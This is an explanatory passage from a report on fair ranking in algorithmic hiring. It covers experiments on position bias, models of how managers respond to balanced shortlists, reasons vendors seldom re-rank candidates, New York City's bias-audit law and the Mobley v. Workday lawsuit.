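In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at position bias. They had 142 crowd workers in Europe shortlist invented candidates for ten jobs, such as factory operative and project manager. Each list had 10 or 20 candidates, some with European names and some with non-European ones, and the two groups were designed to be equally well qualified. The workers chose one or three candidates from each list.

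One version of each list ranked the candidates by rated suitability. The others merged the two groups at random, taking the next person from the favoured group 80% of the time. The table shows how far the shortlisting rate for non-Europeans fell below the rate for Europeans. The last column covers the half of the experiment with the strongest position bias.

| Order of the list | Shortfall, all conditions | Shortfall, strong position bias |
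|---|---|---|
| Mostly Europeans first | 22% | 41% |
| By suitability | 12% | 19% |
| Mostly non-Europeans first | 1% | 2% |

The suitability order gave the groups almost equal exposure, but participants still shortlisted fewer non-Europeans. They shortlisted as many non-Europeans as Europeans when non-Europeans were listed first, and clearly more Europeans when Europeans were listed first. A high rank therefore helped non-European candidates less. The two group-first orders were much more lopsided than DetGreedy would produce, so a standard fair ranking would probably have had a smaller effect.

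Non-European candidates were at a disadvantage when their employers and universities were also foreign. Participants shortlisted 12% of these candidates, compared with 18% of non-Europeans whose names were the only sign of their origin and 17% of Europeans. Prejudice may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers had described these candidates' skills and experience in less common wording, and raters who couldn't see names or institutions also scored them slightly lower (3.04 out of 5, against 3.28).

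Participants made 27% of their choices from the bottom half of the list when they could read full profiles without clicking, compared with 22% when they had to click for details. This share was 31% when candidates were similar in quality and 18% when they varied widely. The second difference needn't reflect bias, since the stronger candidates were mostly near the top. Telling participants that an AI had picked the candidates made no detectable difference.

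### Do crowd workers choose like recruiters?

Crowd workers aren't hiring for an employer and may know little about the job, so they may choose candidates by matching keywords. To see how much this matters, Fabris and colleagues gave a shorter version of the task to 12 people with recruiting experience, ranging from near-beginners to someone who had taken part in more than 1,000 hiring rounds. Most also read from the top down, but they raised concerns that crowd workers have little reason to share. Four looked for candidates who already lived near the job, and one called relocation "usually risky and costly".

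Real recruiters may also put more effort into searching. Kaya and Bogers' study of Jobindex, the Danish job portal, compared the gender balance of candidate lists from recruiters, the matching algorithm, and the two together. According to a summary by NERDS, a Danish research group, the combination produced the fairest lists, followed by recruiters alone and then the algorithm alone, and recruiters' lists were fairer when they deliberated more.

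The crowd experiments are therefore good evidence that order affects choices and that the effect varies by job. They don't reliably show how large the effect would be in a company's own hiring, where recruiters might correct an unbalanced list themselves or have stronger reasons to resist a balanced one.

### When the employer agrees with the algorithm

Even an unprejudiced hiring manager can undo much of a ranking algorithm's correction. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, used records of about 799,000 applicants to eight US technology companies to estimate what would happen if every shortlist had equal numbers of men and women. When most applicants are men, the algorithm has to accept women with lower scores to fill half the list. If the manager judges by similar criteria, he or she will also rate those women lower.

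The effect of a balanced shortlist on hiring depends mainly on the correlation between the algorithm's scores and the manager's. If the correlation is 0, women make up half of those hired, but if it is 1, the shortlist has no effect on who is hired. The researchers trained one model to predict who passed the first screening and another to predict whom the managers then approved, and compared the two sets of predictions.

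| Type of job | Correlation | Women among applicants | Women on shortlist | Women among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Legal and PR | 0.35 | 35% | 50% | 44% |
| Human resources | 0.40 | 41% | 50% | 46% |
| All jobs | 0.43 | 31% | 50% | 41% |

About half of the gain on the shortlist remains after the manager chooses whom to hire. A company that sees women drop from 50% of the shortlist to 41% of hires might accuse its managers of discrimination, although the managers in the model are unbiased by assumption.

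Women gain 13 percentage points in engineering, more than in any other category, although Parasurama and Ipeirotis emphasize that engineering still ends up furthest from equality. The correlation also explains less than the theory might suggest. Finance has a much higher correlation than legal work, yet both start at 35% and end within a percentage point of each other. Across individual jobs, the paper's regression implies that raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers women's share of finalists by about four percentage points.

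No manager in this study saw a balanced shortlist. If managers are prejudiced or resent the policy, fewer women would be hired than the model predicts. But the predictions leave out what managers learn from meeting candidates. Managers therefore probably agree with the algorithm less than predicted, which would make balanced shortlists more effective.

The proposed remedy is to shortlist men and women whom the manager is likely to rate about equally, instead of taking the top scorers of each sex. In simulations, this produced the largest share of women among those hired, with little loss of quality, although the researchers had no data on job performance and had to simulate it too. Matching the shortlist to women's share of applicants, which is closer to what LinkedIn did, reduced the number of women hired, because screeners at these companies were already passing women at a higher rate than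 men and the target lowered women's share of the shortlist.

The model also predicts that employers make better hires when the algorithm doesn't just imitate the manager, provided the accuracy of both is held fixed. This is because two differing opinions carry more information about a candidate than two nearly identical ones. Many ranking algorithms are more likely to imitate recruiters because they learn from recruiters' past choices.

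### Can employers learn from whom they choose?

So far each decision has stood alone, but an employer who chooses somebody also finds out how good they are. Celis, Hays and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term*, extended the one-round model of the Rooney rule to cover this. A panel credits every B with only a fraction of their true value. After each round, it learns the true value of the people it shortlisted and adjusts:

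new a = a × (true value of the shortlist / value the panel expected)

average fraction credited = a / (a + b)

Suppose a starts at 4 and b is fixed at 2, so the panel credits B's with about 67% of their value. It shortlists four A's and one B, all worth 0.9, but counts the B as 0.6. It expects a total of 4.2 and gets 4.5, so a rises to 4.29 and the credited fraction to 68%. If it had shortlisted only A's, the expected and actual totals would have matched and a would have stayed at 4.

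The number of applicants doesn't affect the speed of learning under the Rooney rule, but without the rule, learning slows roughly in proportion to that number, because a biased panel with a large pool can nearly always fill its shortlist with A's.

The model assumes that bias can only shrink. B's are as good as A's by assumption, and the panel sees everyone's value without error, so it never sees evidence that seems to confirm its prejudice. The panel eventually becomes unbiased even without the rule, and the theorems are about how much faster this happens with it. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't apply to a panel that is openly prejudiced or that interviews people only for show.

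They also ran an experiment in which 76 crowd workers picked ten of 100 coloured tiles in each of 25 rounds. Half the tiles were blue, and the number displayed on a blue tile was about two thirds of its true value. Participants saw the true values of their picks after each round. Some participants had to pick at least one blue tile. In the last 15 rounds, this group picked an average of 4.0 blue tiles a round, compared with 2.5 for the others, a difference larger than the one tile required. Their picks were worth 2% less in total than the others' picks. The experiment shows that a small requirement can speed up learning about a misleading number. However, people hold no stereotypes about blue tiles, and prejudice against people may be harder to correct.

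A re-ranked list requires even less of recruiters than the Rooney rule, since they don't have to choose anyone on it. The list can start this kind of learning only if recruiters pick people they would otherwise have passed over.

### When an advantage feeds on itself

Equal exposure may not stop a gap from growing if one group benefits more from each opportunity. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) simulated a social network that suggests people to connect with, as LinkedIn does. Of its 1,000 members, 65% belonged to the majority group, and they began with 30% more connections on average than the minority. With no correction, that lead grew to 60% over 2,500 steps.

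Equal exposure cut the majority's share of attention from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its share of members. The gap in connections between the two groups still widened, though more slowly than with no correction. Members with large networks, most of whom belonged to the majority, looked at suggestions more often and were more likely to connect with the people they saw. The average minority member ended up with only about two more connections than without the correction.

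In a simpler model from the same paper, new members keep joining and well-connected people get suggested most. In one example, minority members make up 35% of the network, and a suggested connection succeeds 70% of the time within a group and 30% of the time between groups. In the long run, the minority holds about 32% of all connections with no correction and 33% with equal exposure.

Gaining professional contacts is different from getting a job, and both models depend on assumptions about who connects with whom. But hiring has similar feedback loops, since a job gives someone experience that raises their score in later searches. *Fair ranking* points out that early clicks can also raise an item's estimated relevance and so its future position. A correction might start a helpful loop if recruiters respond to it, or its effect might fade if they don't. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*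 (2026) concludes that no fairness measure helps in every system, because the result depends on the feedback.

### Evidence from real hiring

LinkedIn's test of DetGreedy stopped at messages. Other field experiments have followed hiring further, but they changed something other than the ranking.

In *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring*, Arslan, Chang and colleagues (2025) worked with managers at a multinational telecommunications company. Women were 12% more likely to appear on the shortlists of managers who saw a brief video about diversity shortly before reviewing CVs. Raconteur's *How behaviourally designed training leads to more diverse hiring* reports that these managers also hired more people from under-represented backgrounds, a wider category than women. This suggests that influencing the person who decides can change who is hired without changing the order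 of the list.

Widening the applicant pool can lead to fewer women being hired. Fleischman and Saxena worked with a firm that aimed job adverts at women in some areas and not in others. The women who applied were equally skilled in both, but the firm hired fewer women where it had advertised to them. After a follow-up test with altered applications, the researchers attributed this partly to evaluators giving more weight to signs of soft skills when they judged women.

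Employers aren't always biased against women. *Affirmative action clauses and gender-neutral hiring of junior scholars* describes an experiment in which Polish academics assessed groups of job candidates with varying proportions of women. They showed no bias against women in their ratings or in their choice of whom to interview.

A large platform could run an experiment on re-ranking itself. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports two trials that emailed job recommendations to 102,314 and 150,000 job seekers. A similar trial with employers could randomly assign each vacancy a re-ranked or an ordinary list of candidates, then count the interviews and offers. If re-ranking raised women's share of hires from 31% to 41%, about 360 hires under each version would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a rise of two percentage points would take about 8,500 hires under each version.

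## Why are fair ranking methods seldom adopted?

Companies seldom adopt fair ranking methods, mainly because the methods bring legal risk and little commercial reward. Missing demographic data, especially on race, is another obstacle. The evidence for this is indirect, because no published survey seems to have asked hiring vendors why they don't re-rank candidates. Each of the usual explanations fits only some cases.

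| Explanation | A case it fits | A case it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | LinkedIn re-ranked by gender but not by race, which only about 6% of its US members report | Software infers gender from first names fairly well, yet no other large product openly re-ranks by gender |
| Legal risk | pymetrics used group data in training but gave every applicant to a job the same pass mark | US and British law lets employers favour disabled applicants, yet no large product openly re-ranks for them |
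| Lack of commercial reward | Engineers at large technology companies spend little time on fairness | LinkedIn gave every recruiter DetGreedy although it hadn't increased messages |
| Poor fit with real pipelines | Barcelona's employment agency can't change how its search platform ranks people | Jobindex runs its own CV database, ranking model and recruiting team |
| Doubt about benefit | Engineers hesitate to try academic methods on live systems | Vendors delete names and other fields, although this often fails to remove bias |

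Software for fair ranking is available, so a lack of tools does little to explain why few selection systems use it. Since 2019, Zehlike, Castillo and their colleagues have offered FA\*IR and DELTR as free Python and Java libraries and as Elasticsearch plug-ins. An engineer can turn on FA\*IR by adding four settings to a search request. But the organization still has to get the group labels and decide what the minimum share should be, and those are the harder parts.

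### A small part of the job

*Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews held in 2022 with 11 people who build recommender systems at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. All the companies had a fairness team, but no participant spent more than 10% of their time on fairness. Most were neutral about spending more. One wished for more time but understood why the company put other measures first.

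The fairness team usually joined a project only after a model had gone into live testing, and most participants could decide whether to act on its advice. One said engineers would normally remove a single feature if the fairness team asked, but anything requiring a lot of work would need a broader discussion. This favours removing features over re-ranking, which needs labels, a target and ongoing maintenance.

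Participants were also wary of applying academic methods to live systems. One said it would be "a disaster" if a model's performance dropped a lot. LinkedIn saw no such drop in its test, but it tested only one product. Participants preferred to write their own fairness measures, typically more than five new ones per project. Half had trouble reusing their companies' older measures, which earlier teams had documented poorly. Some also had thousands of user groups to consider, whereas DetGreedy is guaranteed to meet its minimums only when there are three groups or fewer.

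Company lawyers advised engineers earlier and more clearly than others did, telling them at the start of a project which data, such as sensitive attributes, they must not use. A re-ranker needs a sensitive attribute for every candidate, so an engineer who follows the lawyers' advice will probably leave out the data it requires.

The study is small, and the researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts. They didn't interview the managers who set priorities. The participants worked on many kinds of recommender system, although at least one had to consider fairness to job seekers. Hiring companies face discrimination claims that a video site doesn't, so they may spend more time on fairness.

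### What recruiters and their clients want

A vendor has more reason to re-rank if its customers want balanced lists. For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 10 recruiters, 16 other employees, nine job seekers and five companies about Jobindex, the Danish job portal where Kaya works.

When the researchers asked what fairness meant, most participants said that qualifications should decide and that age, gender and origin shouldn't matter. But when asked how to check a list of 20 qualified candidates for fairness, many compared groups, and several wanted the list to have the same mix as the pool of qualified candidates. Only one participant fully supported equal quotas. A job seeker pointed out that a list for a nursing job with equal numbers of men and women would over-represent men.

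These answers suggest that people don't reject group targets in general, since LinkedIn's target is close to the one they preferred. But the researchers asked only how to judge a list, and some people who like the target might still object to moving a lower-scoring candidate above a higher-scoring one to meet it.

Demand for fair ranking looks weaker among the companies that pay for recruitment. Most of those the researchers approached had no time for an interview or weren't interested. Jobindex employees reported that some clients didn't want new graduates or people close to retirement, and some preferred not to see women who had small children or might take maternity leave. A fair re-ranker would move some of these candidates up the list.

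Recruiters may also fail to notice an unbalanced list, in which case a vendor gets little credit for fixing it. Kaya and Bogers described to recruiters a search for an IT manager in which only men appeared near the top. Some objected, while others assumed that the men were better qualified or that the search terms explained the result. None of them considered whether they would notice such an imbalance themselves.

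LinkedIn is the main exception. It said its customers wanted to find diverse talent, so its re-ranking could have had commercial value even though the number of messages didn't rise. That demand may be weaker in the United States now that federal agencies oppose group preferences.

### One step among many

Galdón-Clavell divides the work of the public employment agency in Barcelona into seven stages, from receiving a vacancy to the employer's final choice. A re-ranker would change only the stage in which the search platform returns a list of profiles.

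A balanced search result might not lead to a balanced shortlist, because the agency's staff have no formal procedure for choosing whom to shortlist. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. The agency also doesn't systematically collect data on whom employers hire, so it would struggle to tell whether a correction had worked.

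Splitting the work between organisations can also worsen the lack of demographic data, because an employer may hold data that the vendor doing the ranking never receives.

Control over the whole process isn't enough to make a company adopt fair ranking. Jobindex could put a re-ranker between its model and its recruiters without asking another company, but its published descriptions mention only a model that matches the text of CVs and adverts. It may still add a fairness correction, because Kaya and Bogers plan to use their interviews to design regular fairness audits.

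### How realistic is the research?

Companies can also reasonably doubt that a method will work in practice. The critical review *Fair ranking* argued in 2022 that most research simplified the problem too much. A typical study took one list, assumed that the relevance scores and group labels were correct, and counted a higher position as a benefit in itself. Real platforms produce many rankings that affect each other. For example, a site can balance its search results and still direct attention mainly to one group through its "similar profiles" suggestions.

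People can also exploit a correction. Suppose the B applicant with a score of 0.88 applies twice under slightly different names. DetGreedy then counts five B's among 11 applicants and gives the copy fifth place. The B with 0.80, who should have had that place, loses an interview. If reserved places depend on what people report about themselves, some may also misstate their group.

The review also criticized researchers for often using criminal risk scores or German credit records because they were available, even though they have little to do with ranking job applicants. Film ratings have a similar problem, and also lack details, such as changes to a site's layout, that affect what people click.

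Later work has answered parts of this criticism. Mehrotra and Vishnoi developed a method for uncertain labels, Akpinar and colleagues simulated effects over time, and Parasurama and Ipeirotis used real applicants' records to estimate how hiring managers would respond to balanced shortlists. The audit of LinkedIn followed the same searches for five days. But each study deals with only one problem, and none considers how candidates might exploit a correction.

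Tests of new algorithms have changed less. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers were still using web search data, film ratings, criminal risk scores and credit records. They can use such data to check whether an algorithm reaches its mathematical goal with an acceptable loss of ranking quality, but not whether it would help anyone get a job. Platforms have the data to test this, but they have little reason to release it or run the experiment while they doubt the benefit.

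This explanation has limits too, because companies commonly delete names and other fields without demanding strong evidence that doing so improves fairness. Doubt probably matters most when a measure is also expensive or legally risky.

### A law that requires measurement

New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits and makes employers publish the impact ratios, but it doesn't require them to correct a low ratio or stop using the tool.

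An audit may not show a re-ranker's effect. For tools that produce scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. In the ten-applicant example, four of the six A's and one of the four B's score above it, so the ratio is 0.375. DetGreedy changes the order but not the scores, so the ratio in an audit of the scores would still be 0.375 after re-ranking. In an audit of who gets the five interviews, the ratio would improve from 0.375 to 1.0.

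Few employers have posted an audit, and those audits may reveal little. Galdón-Clavell cites Gerchick and colleagues, who examined 116 public audits in 2025 and called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

The city can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for each violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). But a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found weak enforcement. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

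An employer with a poor ratio therefore has a reason not to publish it. The figure could help a rejected applicant sue, while the chance of a fine for withholding it appears to have been low.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Lawsuits can cost a vendor much more than these fines. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software from Workday, a large US supplier, and every employer rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023, and others have since joined him. They allege that its tools discriminate by race, age, disability and sex. Workday denies this, and the court hasn't decided whether they do.

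The court first had to decide whether applicants could sue a software vendor. It found no support for treating Workday as an employment agency, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But it accepted that Workday could be its customers' "agent" if they had delegated rejecting and advancing applicants to its software. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin also rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants in such cases, HR Dive reports. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

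On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the plaintiffs had alleged enough of a connection to the state by saying Workday designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. Under California law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, so Workday's liability doesn't depend on its customers'. The ruling also means people who live and apply for jobs elsewhere may be able to sue under California law.

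Lin let one plaintiff pursue a claim that the tools screened her out based on signs of illness, such as medical leave. Lin dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim and a theory about how Workday hired its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. Workday told HR Dive that the claims were false and that its customers made the hiring decisions.

The next dispute is whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed people with age claims to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the collective action. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability claims. Workday says those classes would include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026)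 describes both filings and lists a March 9, 2027 hearing. If Workday wins on the age claims, each person would have to sue separately, and many probably wouldn't.

To belong to the collective, a person must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI features. The plaintiffs challenge three of them. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these tools, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that there is no evidence that the tools assessed most of the 15,000.

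Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the tools are fair, because most applicants anywhere get a rejection or no reply. A better test is whether older applicants got these outcomes more often when the tools were on. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data obtained for the case contains no ages.

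### Correct more or know less?

Missing records can therefore help a defendant, because in a disparate impact case the plaintiffs must first show a difference between groups. In 2025, Mobley asked for the group membership data that Workday had used to check its models for bias. According to District Court, N.D. California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Workday replied that "no such data exists", and the court accepted this. (The reply concerned one specific request, so it doesn't mean that Workday never tested for bias.)

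The plaintiffs also tried to get applicant data that belongs to Workday's customers. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday didn't have to produce it, because Workday had no right to obtain it on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that when the plaintiffs demanded data from outside parties, some told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The judge did order Workday to hand over its official reports on the makeup of its workforce, since it uses the same tools for its own hiring. The EEOC has proposed ending such reports, which could remove this kind of evidence.

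The same ruling let Workday keep its bias tests secret because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and no regulator had received the results. Lin upheld the decision in June. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, written by lawyers who defend employers, calls the decision a "roadmap" and advises companies to keep tests done for legal advice separate from tests done for compliance.

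A company that follows this advice still learns about its tools, and its lawyers can tell engineers to change a model. But Workday restricted the results to people who needed them to give legal advice, and a similar rule at another company could keep the results from the engineers best placed to find the cause of a gap. A company can also advertise its tests while keeping the results secret. Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a public fact sheet, and the judge held that this didn't oblige it to release the results. If it cited good results in court as a defence, however, it would risk having to disclose the data behind them.

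Re-ranking fits badly with this strategy. If a vendor running DetGreedy records each candidate's group and original place, those records could help rejected B's show how few B's the original ranking put near the top, and help A's show who lost a place because of their group. Changing the model before release, or removing a feature, creates much less evidence about individuals.

Other rules push vendors and employers to learn more about bias in their systems. Under California regulations in force since October 2025, whether a company tested for bias and how it responded to the results can count in a discrimination case. Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. If the ruling on direct liability in California stands, vendors there will find it harder to leave the problem to their customers.

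Liability probably encourages vendors to test in private and correct their models without using group labels in the live ranking. The evidence for this is one unfinished case and the advice of defence lawyers. No study seems to have compared vendors' behaviour before and after they faced liability claims. Some vendors have been more open. One of them, pymetrics, gave researchers its records, and they found adverse impact that did not show in its overall averages. That finding may discourage other vendors from sharing their records.
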